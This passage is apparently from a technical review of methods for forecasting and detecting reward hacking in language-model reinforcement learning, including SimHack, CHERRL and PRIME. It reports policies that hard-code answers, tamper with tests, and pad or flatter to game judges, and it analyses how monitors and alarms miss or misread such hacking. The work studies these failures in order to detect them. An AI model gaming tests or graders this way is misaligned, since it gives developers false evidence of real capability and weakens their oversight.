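The ten reference runs took about 133 A100 hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model, which averaged about 49 hours each. A developer can reuse the reference runs to simulate many recipes with almost no extra compute. Five real runs of each of the eight recipes would take about 1,960 hours at that average.

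The 133 hours do not include sampling the initial policy. Deng and colleagues took 1,024 samples for each of the 992 problems, or about a million outputs, roughly 20 times as many as the larger model generates in an average-length training run with the default settings. Sampling doesn't require updating the model, and one set of samples works for every recipe that starts from the same policy, but the method still takes more compute than the reference runs alone.

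### Choosing the order of the prompts

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose a curriculum, the order in which training presents the prompts. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked four that looked promising in simulation, and tested them in real training runs. They compared these with four simpler orders: random, easiest first, most initial hacking first, and most initial hacking last.

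The onset came 96.6% later on average with the four chosen orders than with the simpler ones, for example at about step 197 instead of step 100. Before the onset, the models also wrote correct programs without hacking 4.7% more often in relative terms, such as in about 42% of rollouts instead of 40%. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79.

The delay shows that prompt order matters a great deal, but the simulator's contribution is less clear. People had already designed the candidates to delay hacking, and the comparison did not include real runs of the designs that looked worse in simulation, some of which might have worked just as well. A later onset also helps only if training ends before it.

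Starting with the easiest prompts and using more rollouts per prompt each tended to make hacking begin earlier. The rollout effect doesn't necessarily conflict with the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, which kept the total number of attempts fixed. The programming runs kept 16 prompts per step, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt raised the total from 256 to 1,024 attempts per step. For an exploit with a probability of 0.1% per attempt, this raises the chance of it appearing in a given step from 23% to 64%.

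The learned effects may also help developers find dangerous prompts. Deng and colleagues ranked prompts by how strongly hacks on them increased hacking elsewhere. For the top three, they show outputs that hard-code answers or take shortcuts, although the programming problems have little in common. In the memorization environment, ordinary wrong programs that passed the examples were more common than hard-coding at first, but hard-coding later dominated. A developer who counted early failures would therefore have predicted the wrong behavior. Retraining without the top-ranked prompts would be a stronger test of the ranking.

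### What the simulator has to know in advance

SimHack can only forecast exploits that a developer can already detect, because it learns from rollouts labeled as hacks. It also puts all hacks into one category, so it can't predict when one exploit will replace another. If the larger model finds an exploit that the smaller one never used, the reference runs contain no information about how it spreads. The tests, all on small models, did not include such a case.

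The planned run must also draw its prompts from the same pool as the reference runs, because the simulator learns separate effects for each prompt. A developer who adds new tasks would need new reference runs that include them.

Very rare exploits remain hard to forecast, even for familiar prompts. If 1,024 samples contain no hacks, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% or many times lower. SimHack replaces an estimate of zero with a small positive probability, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The probability chosen can affect when the first simulated hack appears.

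### Simpler forecasts and other rewards

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast based on how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, so a forecaster may not need to model every prompt. If $\pi$ is the behavior's share of outputs and $g$ is its reward advantage, the behavior's log-odds change at a rate proportional to $g\pi(1-\pi)$. A behavior becomes more common if $g$ is positive, becomes less common if $g$ is negative, and stays about as common as it was if $g$ is near zero.

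The equation has one constant, which the developers fitted to a single run and reused for others. Across 318 post-training runs, its predictions were more accurate than those based on the initial rate alone. The developers also used it to forecast misbehavior detected by a grader. Like SimHack, the method depends on a grader that can detect the behavior. It needs much less data than SimHack, but its equation has no terms for prompt order or for the spread of a behavior from one prompt to another.

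SimHack forecasts different recipes under one reward. To compare rewards, a developer could use *PoEM* (2026), which combines policies already trained on other rewards to approximate the policy that a new reward would produce. The developer could then inspect the approximated policy's outputs for hacking before training. In one experiment, policies trained with smaller reward models helped predict the result of training with a larger one. PoEM predicts the outcome of training but not the step at which hacking begins, and its experiments kept the training prompts fixed.

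### Does "Predictable GRPO" predict divergence?

Another approach is to fit a formula to the reward curve and look for signs that progress on the training problems no longer carries over to new ones. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, derive such a formula by treating the average reward like a weight on a damped spring that settles toward a resting point:

$$R(t)=R_\infty-(R_\infty-R_0)(1+\omega t)e^{-\omega t}$$

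$R_0$ is the initial reward, $R_\infty$ is the plateau, and $\omega$ sets the speed. The reward rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off. Three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained on GSM8K problems, using groups of 4 and 16 rollouts. The formula explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward in every case.

To look for hacking, they calculate how much of its total rise each reward has completed:

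$$u(t)=\frac{R(t)-R_0}{R_\infty-R_0}$$

Suppose the training reward started at 0.3, has reached 0.6 and will level off at 0.7, so its progress is 75%. If the reward on held-out problems has risen from 0.3 to 0.4 and will level off at 0.5, its progress is 50%. Ghosh and colleagues treat this lag as a sign of reward hacking.

This describes a divergence only after the run has ended, because both plateaus come from fits to the complete run. Ghosh and colleagues also compare how fast the two rewards approach their plateaus within a moving window. That comparison can show when held-out progress fell behind, but it uses the same plateaus, so a developer would have to forecast them to calculate it during training.

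The plateau is hard to estimate from early data. Near the start, the formula is approximately $R_0+(R_\infty-R_0)\,\omega^2t^2/2$, so a high plateau with slow progress looks much like a low plateau with fast progress. For example, under the full formula, a total rise of 0.4 with $\omega=0.01$ produces a gain of 0.036 by step 50, and a total rise of 0.8 with $\omega=0.0071$ produces a gain of 0.040. These gains are too close to distinguish in a noisy run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports the same problem with the S-shaped curves that researchers often fit to reinforcement learning, because they cannot reliably estimate the ceiling until a run levels off.

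The test for hacking also has more basic weaknesses. It measures each reward's progress relative to that reward's own plateau, so a run can look healthy even if the held-out reward levels off far below the training reward, as long as both rise at the same pace. The held-out problems also use the same kind of answer check as the training problems, so an exploit that works on both would not make the held-out reward lag behind. Because of this shared check, the test detects poor generalization to new problems, not a gap between the proxy and the true objective.

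Even the lags that Ghosh and colleagues found are questionable. They found the clearest ones in two models trained with groups of 4, but in those runs the formula explained only about 55% to 69% of the variation in the held-out reward. They attribute the poor fit to too few evaluations, which would also make the estimated lags unreliable. One of the two models, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, improved from 25.6% to 40.3% on GSM-Plus, a separate set of similar problems. With groups of 16 it reached only 30.8%, so the run with the warning sign generalized better on this benchmark.

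The paper does make one prediction in advance, but it is about unstable training. The formula implies that the reward should start to oscillate if the model generates rollouts with an outdated copy of itself for too many steps. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in a toy problem with eight possible outputs, after measuring the one unknown constant in a separate stable run. The oscillations began close to the predicted limit when the learning rate was small. Ghosh and colleagues have not yet tested the limit on a language model, and reward hacking can occur without this instability.

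Fitting held-out performance directly is a better basis for a forecast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to the pass rate on 1,000 prompts kept out of training, leaving out the earliest measurements because they make the fit less stable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well fitted curves predict later performance and found that their reliability depends on the training data and the subject tested. In its experiments, two models were trained on the same mathematics problems, and their performance changed in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Also, because the S-shaped curve only rises toward a ceiling, even a perfect fit to early data could not forecast a later decline.

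## Which training measurements change before hacking becomes visible?

Once a run has started, developers no longer have to rely on data from other runs. Training software logs dozens of measurements at every step, most with almost no overhead. Ideally, one of them would change before the hack rate does. But training can fail in two ways that look quite different in the logs, and a measurement that predicts one may not predict the other.

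### Hacking and collapse

The proxy reward keeps rising during reward hacking, whereas in training collapse it falls because the policy loses abilities it used to have. The policy may repeat itself, stop using its tools or write nonsense. Developers soon notice a collapse because they watch the proxy reward anyway, but hacking looks like success on the same chart. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

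*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) turns the distinction into a rule that compares a policy's answers to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints, using a language-model judge in place of the true reward.

| | Judge's score rises | Judge's score falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy reward rises** | Real improvement | Reward hacking |
| **Proxy reward falls** | Improvement that the proxy misses | Collapse |

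The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. With PPO and no KL penalty, 37 of 256 comparisons showed hacking, 27 showed collapse and 26 showed real improvement. In most of the others, at least one of the two scores did not change.

Averages hid much of the hacking. Between steps 600 and 1,000 in that setting, the average proxy reward fell and the average judge score rose, but 12 of the 64 prompts showed hacking. With a different KL penalty, both averages fell between steps 250 and 350, which looks like a collapse, yet 7 of the 64 prompts showed hacking. To distinguish hacking from collapse, a developer has to compare answers prompt by prompt.

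The remedies for collapse and hacking also differ. A lower learning rate might prevent a collapse, but it may only postpone hacking, since the evaluator still rewards the exploit. Verma's checklist for troubled runs recommends examining the parts of the reward and auditing the model's behavior if the reward rises while evaluation results fall. If entropy collapses and then explodes, it recommends checking entropy, the spread of rewards and output length.

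### What the usual statistics measure

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent that uses tools works in turns, taking an action and reading the result in each one.

| Measurement | What it measures | Why it might move early | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Distance from the initial policy | An exploit makes unusual outputs more likely | Any learning, honest or not |
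| Entropy | How evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens | The policy settles on one way of earning reward | Growing confidence in correct answers |
| Output length | Tokens per output | Padding pleases the judge, or a shortcut skips work | Harder prompts, longer reasoning, length limits |
| Gradient norm | Size of the parameter change that a batch calls for | A rare exploit earns a large advantage | A first honest success on a hard problem, numerical errors |
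| Reward variance | How much rewards differ between rollouts | Only some rollouts use the exploit | Any skill the policy has half learned |
| Number of turns | How long an agent works before it answers | The agent stops checking its work or repeats a rewarded action | Easier tasks, turn limits, better planning |

Developers usually log one figure per batch for measurements such as KL divergence and entropy, and a rare exploit barely changes it. If an exploit grows from 0.16% of outputs to 2%, and nothing else changes, the KL divergence rises by only about 0.03 nats. Entropy is even less sensitive. Using the exploit or not is a binary choice, so it adds at most 0.69 nats to the entropy of a whole output, or about 0.0007 nats per token in a 1,000-token output.

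Average length also barely changes when hacks are rare. Suppose honest programs average 1,000 tokens and hacks average 200. At a hack rate of 2%, the average length falls by 16 tokens. If lengths have a standard deviation of 400 tokens, the average over 256 rollouts has a standard error of 25, so the change is too small to detect. The hack rate would have to reach about 6% before the average moved by two standard errors. Length works better for exploits that affect every output a little, such as gradual padding. None of these statistics can reveal an exploit that the policy has learned but not yet used. Detecting one would require probes of the policy's internal activations.

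When a statistic does move, the cause is often unclear. With pass-or-fail rewards, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. As $p$ rises from 10% to 50% and then 95%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.05. It follows the same path whether the policy is learning to write correct programs or to tamper with the tests. Rising variance is a general warning sign for tipping points, but here it accompanies useful changes as well as harmful ones.

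In Abahana's data, outputs that showed hacking were slightly longer than others, but the correlation between length and hacking was only 0.083, so length explained less than 1% of the variation in hacking.

### Warnings of collapse

One useful measurement has nothing to do with the outputs' content. Training systems usually generate rollouts with fast inference software and calculate the updates with separate training software. Both use the same parameters, but they round numbers differently and so give slightly different probabilities to the same token. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, study this mismatch using the ratio

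$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(\text{token})}.$$

If a token has a probability of 50% in the inference software and 45% in the training software, $\rho$ is 0.9. The mismatch at a training step is the standard deviation of $\rho$ over all tokens, which is zero if the two programs agree exactly. Small differences compound over long outputs. With a mismatch of 0.01 and independent errors, the probability of an 8,000-token answer would typically differ between the programs by a factor of about 2.4.

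Dong and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, on mathematics problems. The mismatch between training and inference kept growing, even though the system copied the latest parameters to the inference software at every step. Simple rounding errors would not be expected to accumulate like this.

Their explanation is that the rounding errors change how much each token counts in an update. This is roughly equivalent to adding an extra term to the objective:

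$$\Delta J \approx \sum \operatorname{Cov}\left(X,\ \rho^{-1}\right)$$

Here $X$ is a token's ordinary contribution to the objective. If the contributions and the errors are correlated, training pushes the policy toward parameters where the two programs disagree more. Dong and colleagues tested this by correcting the tokens' weights without making the programs agree. The mismatch then grew more slowly, entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy on separate problems improved.

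They also found that stricter limits on the updates for individual tokens made the mismatch grow faster, although developers use such limits to keep training stable. A method that limits updates for whole answers did not produce the same growth. The normal level of mismatch therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the hardware and numerical precision, so a threshold from one system may not suit another.

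Developers of mixture-of-experts models already watch the mismatch for signs of instability. These experiments show that the mismatch grows alongside other problems, but not that it usually starts growing before them. They compare training curves without setting an alarm threshold, so they provide no count of false alarms.

Dong and colleagues call the mechanism "objective-level hacking", although it can occur without a flaw in the evaluator. A policy could also learn to tamper with its tests while the two programs agree perfectly, so a low mismatch between them isn't evidence that a run is free of reward hacking.

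For agents, a change in strategy may show up in the number of turns before it shows up in the reward. Suppose a search agent makes a second search on 30% of questions, which raises its chance of answering those questions correctly from 30% to 80%. If that share falls to 20%, the average number of searches falls from 1.3 to 1.2, which is more than three standard errors over 256 rollouts. Accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, but its standard error is about 3 points, so a developer could easily mistake the fall for noise.

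The same drop in turns would be an improvement if the second search had been unnecessary. An increase can also be a bad sign. Verma lists tool-call spamming among the failures of a search agent trained without rewards for its behavior. So an alarm needs a direction and a threshold chosen beforehand, and it needs to be tested on healthy runs. A book organized around failed runs can't show how often the number of turns changes harmlessly.

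A direct check of accuracy requires a large enough evaluation. In one of Verma's evaluations, the ranking of the results changed when the number of samples increased from 36 to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500.

### Testing whether a gain is superficial

A developer can also find out what a judge is rewarding by altering the output and scoring it again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five versions of an output with different formatting, for example without its headers, and five more with the same formatting but different wording. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is the average score lost by changing the format and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the average lost by changing the wording, their statistic is

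$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}}.$$

The actual formula has a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. An output counts as gaming the judge if $G$ is above 0.6.

In one example, a clear summary's score fell by 0.08 when the format changed and by 0.15 when the wording changed, so $G$ was 0.35. The score of a repetitive answer full of bullet points fell by 0.31 when the format changed but rose by 0.12 when the wording changed, so $G$ was about 1.6. The judge had given both outputs just over 8 out of 10, but human raters gave the summary 7.9 and the repetitive answer 5.1.

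$G$ lies between 0 and 1, as the paper describes it, only if neither loss is negative. If the repetitive answer had lost only 0.10 from the format changes, $G$ would have been −5 and the answer would have passed the test. The ratio also ignores the size of the losses. An output that lost 0.03 and 0.01 would have a $G$ of 0.75 and count as gaming, although neither change matters much.

The altered versions must keep the original meaning, so Akter and colleagues check them with automatic similarity measures. About 94% of the format changes pass. The false-positive rate is 18.3% among those that fail and 6.2% among those that pass.

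The headline results for language models are 74.2% precision (the share of flagged outputs that were gaming) and 78.6% recall (the share of gaming outputs that the method flagged). These cannot be averages, because the paper's breakdown by task and judge shows them as the figures for the best of eight combinations. Another table gives overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%. People labeled 1,200 outputs, of which about 205 were gaming. At the overall figures, the method flagged about 215 outputs, was right about 154 of them, and missed 51 others.

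These results come from combining the stress test with two other detectors, one for invalid reasoning and one for a falling correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. The stress test alone caught 12% to 18% of exploits that don't depend on formatting, such as flattery, invented citations and confident false claims. The correlation detector caught 67% to 71% of these, but it needs human ratings.

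The paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots, measured on 2,156 expert-labeled episodes. These figures come from six other detectors, so they are not evidence for the stress test. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported them for the same detectors. The two detectors that contribute most compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which developers usually cannot measure during training.

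### What does a lead of three checkpoints mean?

Akter and colleagues treated an unusually large drop in the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings as a warning. They report that, in runs with ten checkpoints, this warning came a median of three checkpoints before visible decline, which they defined as the first checkpoint at which people preferred the model's outputs less than half the time. In summarization runs, the warning came at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 as the judge and at checkpoint 3 with Llama 3 70B.

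This lead is less useful than it sounds because the alarm depends on human ratings, which already measure the true objective. The turning point, where the win rate peaks, may also come well before the win rate falls below 50%. For example, if the win rate peaked at checkpoint 3 and fell below 50% at checkpoint 7, an alarm at checkpoint 4 would have a lead of three checkpoints but still come after the turning point.

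The alarms also came during the first five checkpoints, which the paper's procedure reserves for calibration. It allows no alarms in that period, so a developer who followed it would not have received a warning at checkpoint 3 or 4.

Akter and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 for $G$ on validation data and fixed it before the final test on held-out combinations of task, model and judge. Performance fell only slightly on new kinds of alterations, such as reordering sentences. The false alarm rate, counted per output instead of per run, was 6.2% in the main test and 3.2% in a separate test on outputs that had really improved.

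That difference matters over a whole run because the system intervenes when the detectors flag more than 10% of a batch. If each batch has 50 outputs, there is no gaming and errors are independent, a 6.2% rate would cause at least one false intervention in about 60% of runs with ten checkpoints, compared with about 5% of runs at a 3.2% rate.

In the experiments, the human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4% when the system penalized flagged outputs or changed judges. Using the same extra computation without the detectors raised it only to 54.2%. A warning can therefore be useful even if it comes after the turning point.

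### Locating a known onset from training logs

Measuring a lead requires knowing when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this possible by building CHERRL, an environment with a planted bias in the judge:

$$\text{proxy reward}=\text{clean score}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the output has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself and a fixed structure. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general instructions and on medical questions, with one bias per run. Six of the eight runs turned to hacking. The closing phrase never took over in the instruction-following run, and the fixed structure never took over in the medical one.

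The onset is the first step at which two smoothed measurements both pass their thresholds. One is the gap between the proxy reward and the clean score, and the other is the share of high-scoring outputs with the planted feature. Wang and colleagues chose 12 pairs of thresholds in advance and took the most common resulting step as the onset. Since the bonus is 0.5, the gap thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to 16% to 24% of outputs earning it. For the fixed structure, the 12 results range from step 301 to step 443, so even a planted exploit may not have a sharp beginning.

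They then gave language-model agents the training logs, which contained the prompts, outputs, grading criteria and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. The table compares the best version of an agent designed for the task, Claude Code (a general coding agent) using Anthropic's Opus model, and a simple monitor that read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Planted feature and task | Onset (range) | Specialized agent | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
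|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Structure, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Closing phrase, medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | Missed |
| Words, medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | Missed |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | Missed |

Four of the specialized agent's six answers fall inside the range, and the other two are 5 and 6 steps early. The agent compared outputs from early and late in training, guessed what had changed, wrote code to count it, and then searched for the step where the change began to spread. This cost about 5 cents per run. The simple monitor did no better when it also received the scores.

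The two early answers do not show that the agent could have given a warning, because it had read the whole log, including the steps after the exploit had taken over, and knew what to look for when it went back to the beginning. When limited to a few tool calls, it often placed the onset near the end of the run, where the exploit was obvious. An agent watching a live run would have only the early outputs, where the exploit is hardest to see.

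The agents reported a step and an explanation but gave no numerical alarm threshold. All six logs contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often an agent would report hacking in a run without it. The researchers had also used one of the six runs, the one with planted words and general instructions, while developing the specialized agent.

Some of the mistakes came from misreading ordinary trends. Claude Code with Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, placed the onset of self-praise in the medical run at step 158, about 300 steps too early, because it mistook growing output length for the hack. With Opus, it placed the onset of the fixed structure 180 steps too early after detecting a general increase in formatting. In a live run, both would have been false alarms about the planted exploit.

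CHERRL also provides a measurement from before any onset. For the first 60 steps, Wang and colleagues calculated how strongly each planted feature went together with good answers, using the odds ratio

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid T))}{P(B\mid \text{not }T)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid \text{not }T))}$$

where $B$ means that the output has the feature and $T$ that its clean score is above 0.5. If 12% of good answers and 10% of bad ones have the feature, the ratio is about 1.2.

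On each task, features with higher ratios took over sooner. For general instructions, ratios of 0.53, 0.86 and 1.09 preceded onsets at steps 478, 301 and 116. For medical questions, ratios of 0.57, 0.91 and 1.02 preceded onsets at steps 460, 91 and 68. This is likely because training on good answers also reinforces the features they tend to have, which makes those features more common even without the bonus.

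The pattern does not hold perfectly across the two tasks, since the feature with the highest ratio took over later than two others. Six runs is also a very small sample, and the researchers chose the 60-step window knowing that no run had reached onset by then. Like SimHack, the odds ratio works only for exploits that a developer already knows how to detect.

### A warning model and the problem of noisy scores

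Abahana tested whether several measurements together could predict hacking on a prompt before it happened. A statistical model predicted whether comparing the current checkpoint with the next would show hacking, with an AUC of 0.821. Its inputs were the current proxy reward, two judges' scores, KL divergence, the reward model's uncertainty, and the answer's length, variety and repetitiveness.

The paper reports a precision of 16.7% and a recall of 78.9%. On the test set of 576 comparisons (30% of 1,920), these figures mean that the model flagged about 180, catching 30 of the 38 cases of hacking and raising 150 false alarms. The model could help a developer decide which outputs to review, but stopping a run at every alarm would be impractical. Another model with almost the same AUC, 0.813, flagged only 17 comparisons and caught 4 cases, so the AUC alone doesn't show how useful an alarm will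 be.

The strongest predictor was a high current score from the main judge. A low current proxy reward also made the model more likely to predict hacking. KL divergence and uncertainty, which might be expected to rise before hacking, had small negative weights. These weights suggest that the model was picking up the tendency of noisy scores to move back toward their average, rather than a warning sign. An answer that happened to get a high judge score and a low proxy reward will probably get a lower judge score and a higher proxy reward next time, which the study's rule counts as hacking.

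A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose training has no effect at all, and both scores are independent random draws at every checkpoint. If an answer's proxy reward is at percentile $u$ and its judge score at percentile $v$, both written as numbers from 0 to 1, the next comparison will show "hacking" with probability

$$(1-u)\,v.$$

Ranking answers by this probability gives an AUC of 0.82. This is close to the reported figure partly by coincidence, since many of the real scores did not change and the model also used other measurements. But the calculation shows that an AUC this high is possible without any real sign that hacking is approaching.

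The study's scores were probably quite noisy, because each judge scored each answer only once. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, the number of hacking cases fell from 127 to 86. Scoring each answer several times would reduce the noise. A model that used only the current proxy and judge scores would be a fairer baseline than guessing.

Abahana also split the comparisons at random, so the same 64 prompts and training runs appear in both the test set and the rest of the data. The false-alarm count therefore applies to prompts and runs already in the rest of the data, and the paper recommends testing on new ones.

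## Does a model understand an exploit before it uses it?

A policy might be able to explain an exploit before the training statistics show the exploit being used, and a developer could find out by asking. Beigi and colleagues tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter coding model that began to hack frequently around step 164. They checked whether it could judge if a program solves its task, predict if an incomplete set of tests would accept the program, and explain how the program could pass those tests without solving the task. They call the combination of these abilities PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation).

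### How to measure what a policy knows

One measurement uses the chain of thought, the reasoning that the policy writes before its program. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read this reasoning and scored each ability from 0 to 5.

Another measurement uses direct questions. At every checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same tasks and finished programs and asked it one question for each ability, without revealing any test results. The same two judges scored the answers. The judges' labels matched human labels 92% of the time in an audit of 600 examples from both measurements.

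The last measurement uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For each ability, the researchers took activations from just before the policy answered and found a direction in them that separated cases with high-scoring answers from cases with low-scoring ones. These directions ranked a high-scoring case above a low-scoring one 85% to 90% of the time on new examples, and 81% to 86% of the time on types of exploit left out of the fitting.

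For forecasting, Beigi and colleagues combine the answers to the direct questions into one score:

$$\Phi_t=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[C_{i,t}\ge 4,\ P_{i,t}\ge 4,\ E_{i,t}\ge 4\right]$$

$D$ is a fixed set of programs that pass the incomplete tests but fail the complete ones. $C$, $P$ and $E$ are the policy's scores at step $t$ for judging correctness, predicting the tests and explaining the exploit. If the policy scores at least 4 on all three for 35 of 100 such programs, then $\Phi$ is 0.35.

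The questions help the policy a lot. In one of them, the policy is asked how a program could pass limited tests while failing its task, so it can score well without ever thinking about the tests in its ordinary work. The scoring rules also reward clear, specific answers without requiring them to be right.

### The order in which the abilities appear

| | Step, by direct questions | Step, by activations |
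|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining the exploit | 103 | 96 |

For the direct questions, each step given is the one at which the measurement passed 0.25. By the quarter rule, sustained hacking began about 60 steps after the policy became able to explain exploits.

The early date for judging correctness, step 27, marks the start of a tendency to give clear verdicts, but at step 40 those verdicts were mostly wrong. In its reasoning, the policy called 82% of the fixed hacks correct and 11% incorrect. By step 200, it called 14% correct and 74% incorrect. The combined score is less open to this problem, since a policy can hardly explain how a program cheats while insisting that it works.

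The order may also partly reflect how hard the questions are, since giving a verdict on a program is easier than naming a specific flaw in its tests. A policy that was simply getting better at answering questions about code would probably pass the thresholds in the same order.

The activations gave slightly earlier dates, but the researchers fitted the directions at step 200, when hacking was already common. A developer at step 96 could get those directions only from an earlier run that had already gone wrong. However, the policy read the same text at every checkpoint, so the rise in the signal must come from changes in the policy.

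Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy on tasks without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. The directions therefore affect hacking. Removing them also reduced the number of programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones, and increased ordinary failures, so the effect was not limited to hacking.

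None of this shows that the policy could explain an exploit before first using it. A policy with a 3% hack rate already writes about four hacks in a batch of 128, so it may have learned to explain exploits partly because training had rewarded some of them. EleutherAI also found that early exploits looked accidental, which fits poorly with the idea that understanding comes first, though that finding comes from supervised training.

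The direct questions revealed more of every ability than the chain of thought did. About a third of the exploit explanations they produced did not appear in the policy's written reasoning.

### Does the score forecast hacking?

Sustained hacking followed sooner when the combined score was higher. At a score of 0.55, it began within about 20 steps. At 0.35, it began within about 40 steps, and at 0.15, it took more than 60.

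Both the score and the hack rate rise during training, so the score might add no information beyond the current hack rate. To check this, Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measurements. The table gives the average hack rate 20 steps later.

| Combined score now | Hack rate now under 5% | 5% to 15% | 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
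| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score reached 37%, while those that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%. A developer looking only at the initial hack rate would have expected the second group to end up hacking more.

This is the paper's best evidence, but the comparison does not control for training step. Among checkpoints with little hacking, those with high scores probably come from later in training and so are closer to the onset anyway. An alarm that went off at step 124 of every run, where the average score passed 0.35, would have had the same average lead of 40 steps. A stronger test would compare checkpoints from the same step of different runs, or use a new recipe with a much earlier or later onset.

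The jump from under 5% to 37% is also surprisingly fast, since the average run needed about 16 steps to go from 25% to 40%. Individual runs can rise more steeply than their average if they start rising at different times, but the high-score group may also contain only a few unusual checkpoints. If 200 checkpoints were spread evenly, each of the nine groups would have about 22, and neighboring checkpoints from one run are too similar to count as independent evidence.

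Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, meaning it summarizes these runs and was not fixed in advance as an alarm level. Nearby thresholds give the same order of events, but a developer can't lower the threshold much to get an earlier warning, because honest policies already score about 0.15.

The score also explained 77% of the variation across checkpoints in how often the policy gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and it rose about 45 steps before the rate of those answers did. Two quantities that both rise during training will usually correlate strongly, so the 45-step lead is more informative than the 77%, although an alarm based on the step number could match that lead.

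### What happens when the reward changes?

Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the policy at about step 180, when it hacked in 40% of rollouts and scored 0.74. They then continued training each copy with a different reward.

In each of three copies, they repaired the tests against two of the three known types of exploit. Hacking shifted to the remaining type, which made up 85% to 91% of all hacks 60 steps later. The policy became better at explaining that type 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more. That is much less warning than in the original run, perhaps because the policy was already hacking.

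The researchers trained another copy on the true reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its combined score barely changed and was still 0.71 at the end of the comparison. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the faulty tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 originally.

A low hack rate therefore describes what a policy does under its current evaluator and is little help in predicting how it would respond to a weaker one. If a developer trained on well-tested problems until hacking had almost disappeared, then added problems with poor tests, they couldn't tell from the earlier low rate how quickly hacking could return.

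However, comparing 22 steps with 164 exaggerates the role of retained knowledge. The original run had to discover its exploits, while the retrained policy still used them in 3% of rollouts at the start. At the constant growth rate fitted to Prime Intellect's planted word, the hack rate would rise from 3% to 25% in only about 11 steps, whatever the policy understood. A fairer comparison would count steps in both runs from a hack rate of 3%.

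With random rewards, however, the score fell from 0.74 toward 0.15 over 70 steps, and the hack rate stayed between 4% and 7%. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the ability decays only when the reward has no consistent pattern. The score may also have fallen because random rewards made the policy worse at answering questions in general.

### False alarms and other models

The copy trained on the true reward is also the paper's clearest example of a false alarm. It hardly hacked, yet its score stayed at about twice the 0.35 threshold. In the original run, crossing that threshold was followed by sustained hacking within 20 steps. When the researchers fixed the tests to block all three known types of exploit, the score still ended at 0.73, so an alarm based on it would keep going off after a developer had fixed the problem.

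Runs with other models used the same faulty tests and the same training budget.

| Model | Final score | Final hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.65 | 45% to 50% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 48% |

Only the smallest model never came near sustained hacking, and its score also stayed low. One such run is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the model may have scored low because small models are bad at explaining code. These are final values, so they show that the score and hacking go together but not that the score rose first in every model.

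The Instruct version of Llama, which was trained further to follow instructions, scored highest but hacked no more than the ordinary version. Instruction tuning raised the score in all three model families tested. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppressed the hacking. Tuned models may also score higher just because they are better at answering questions, in which case each model would need its own threshold.

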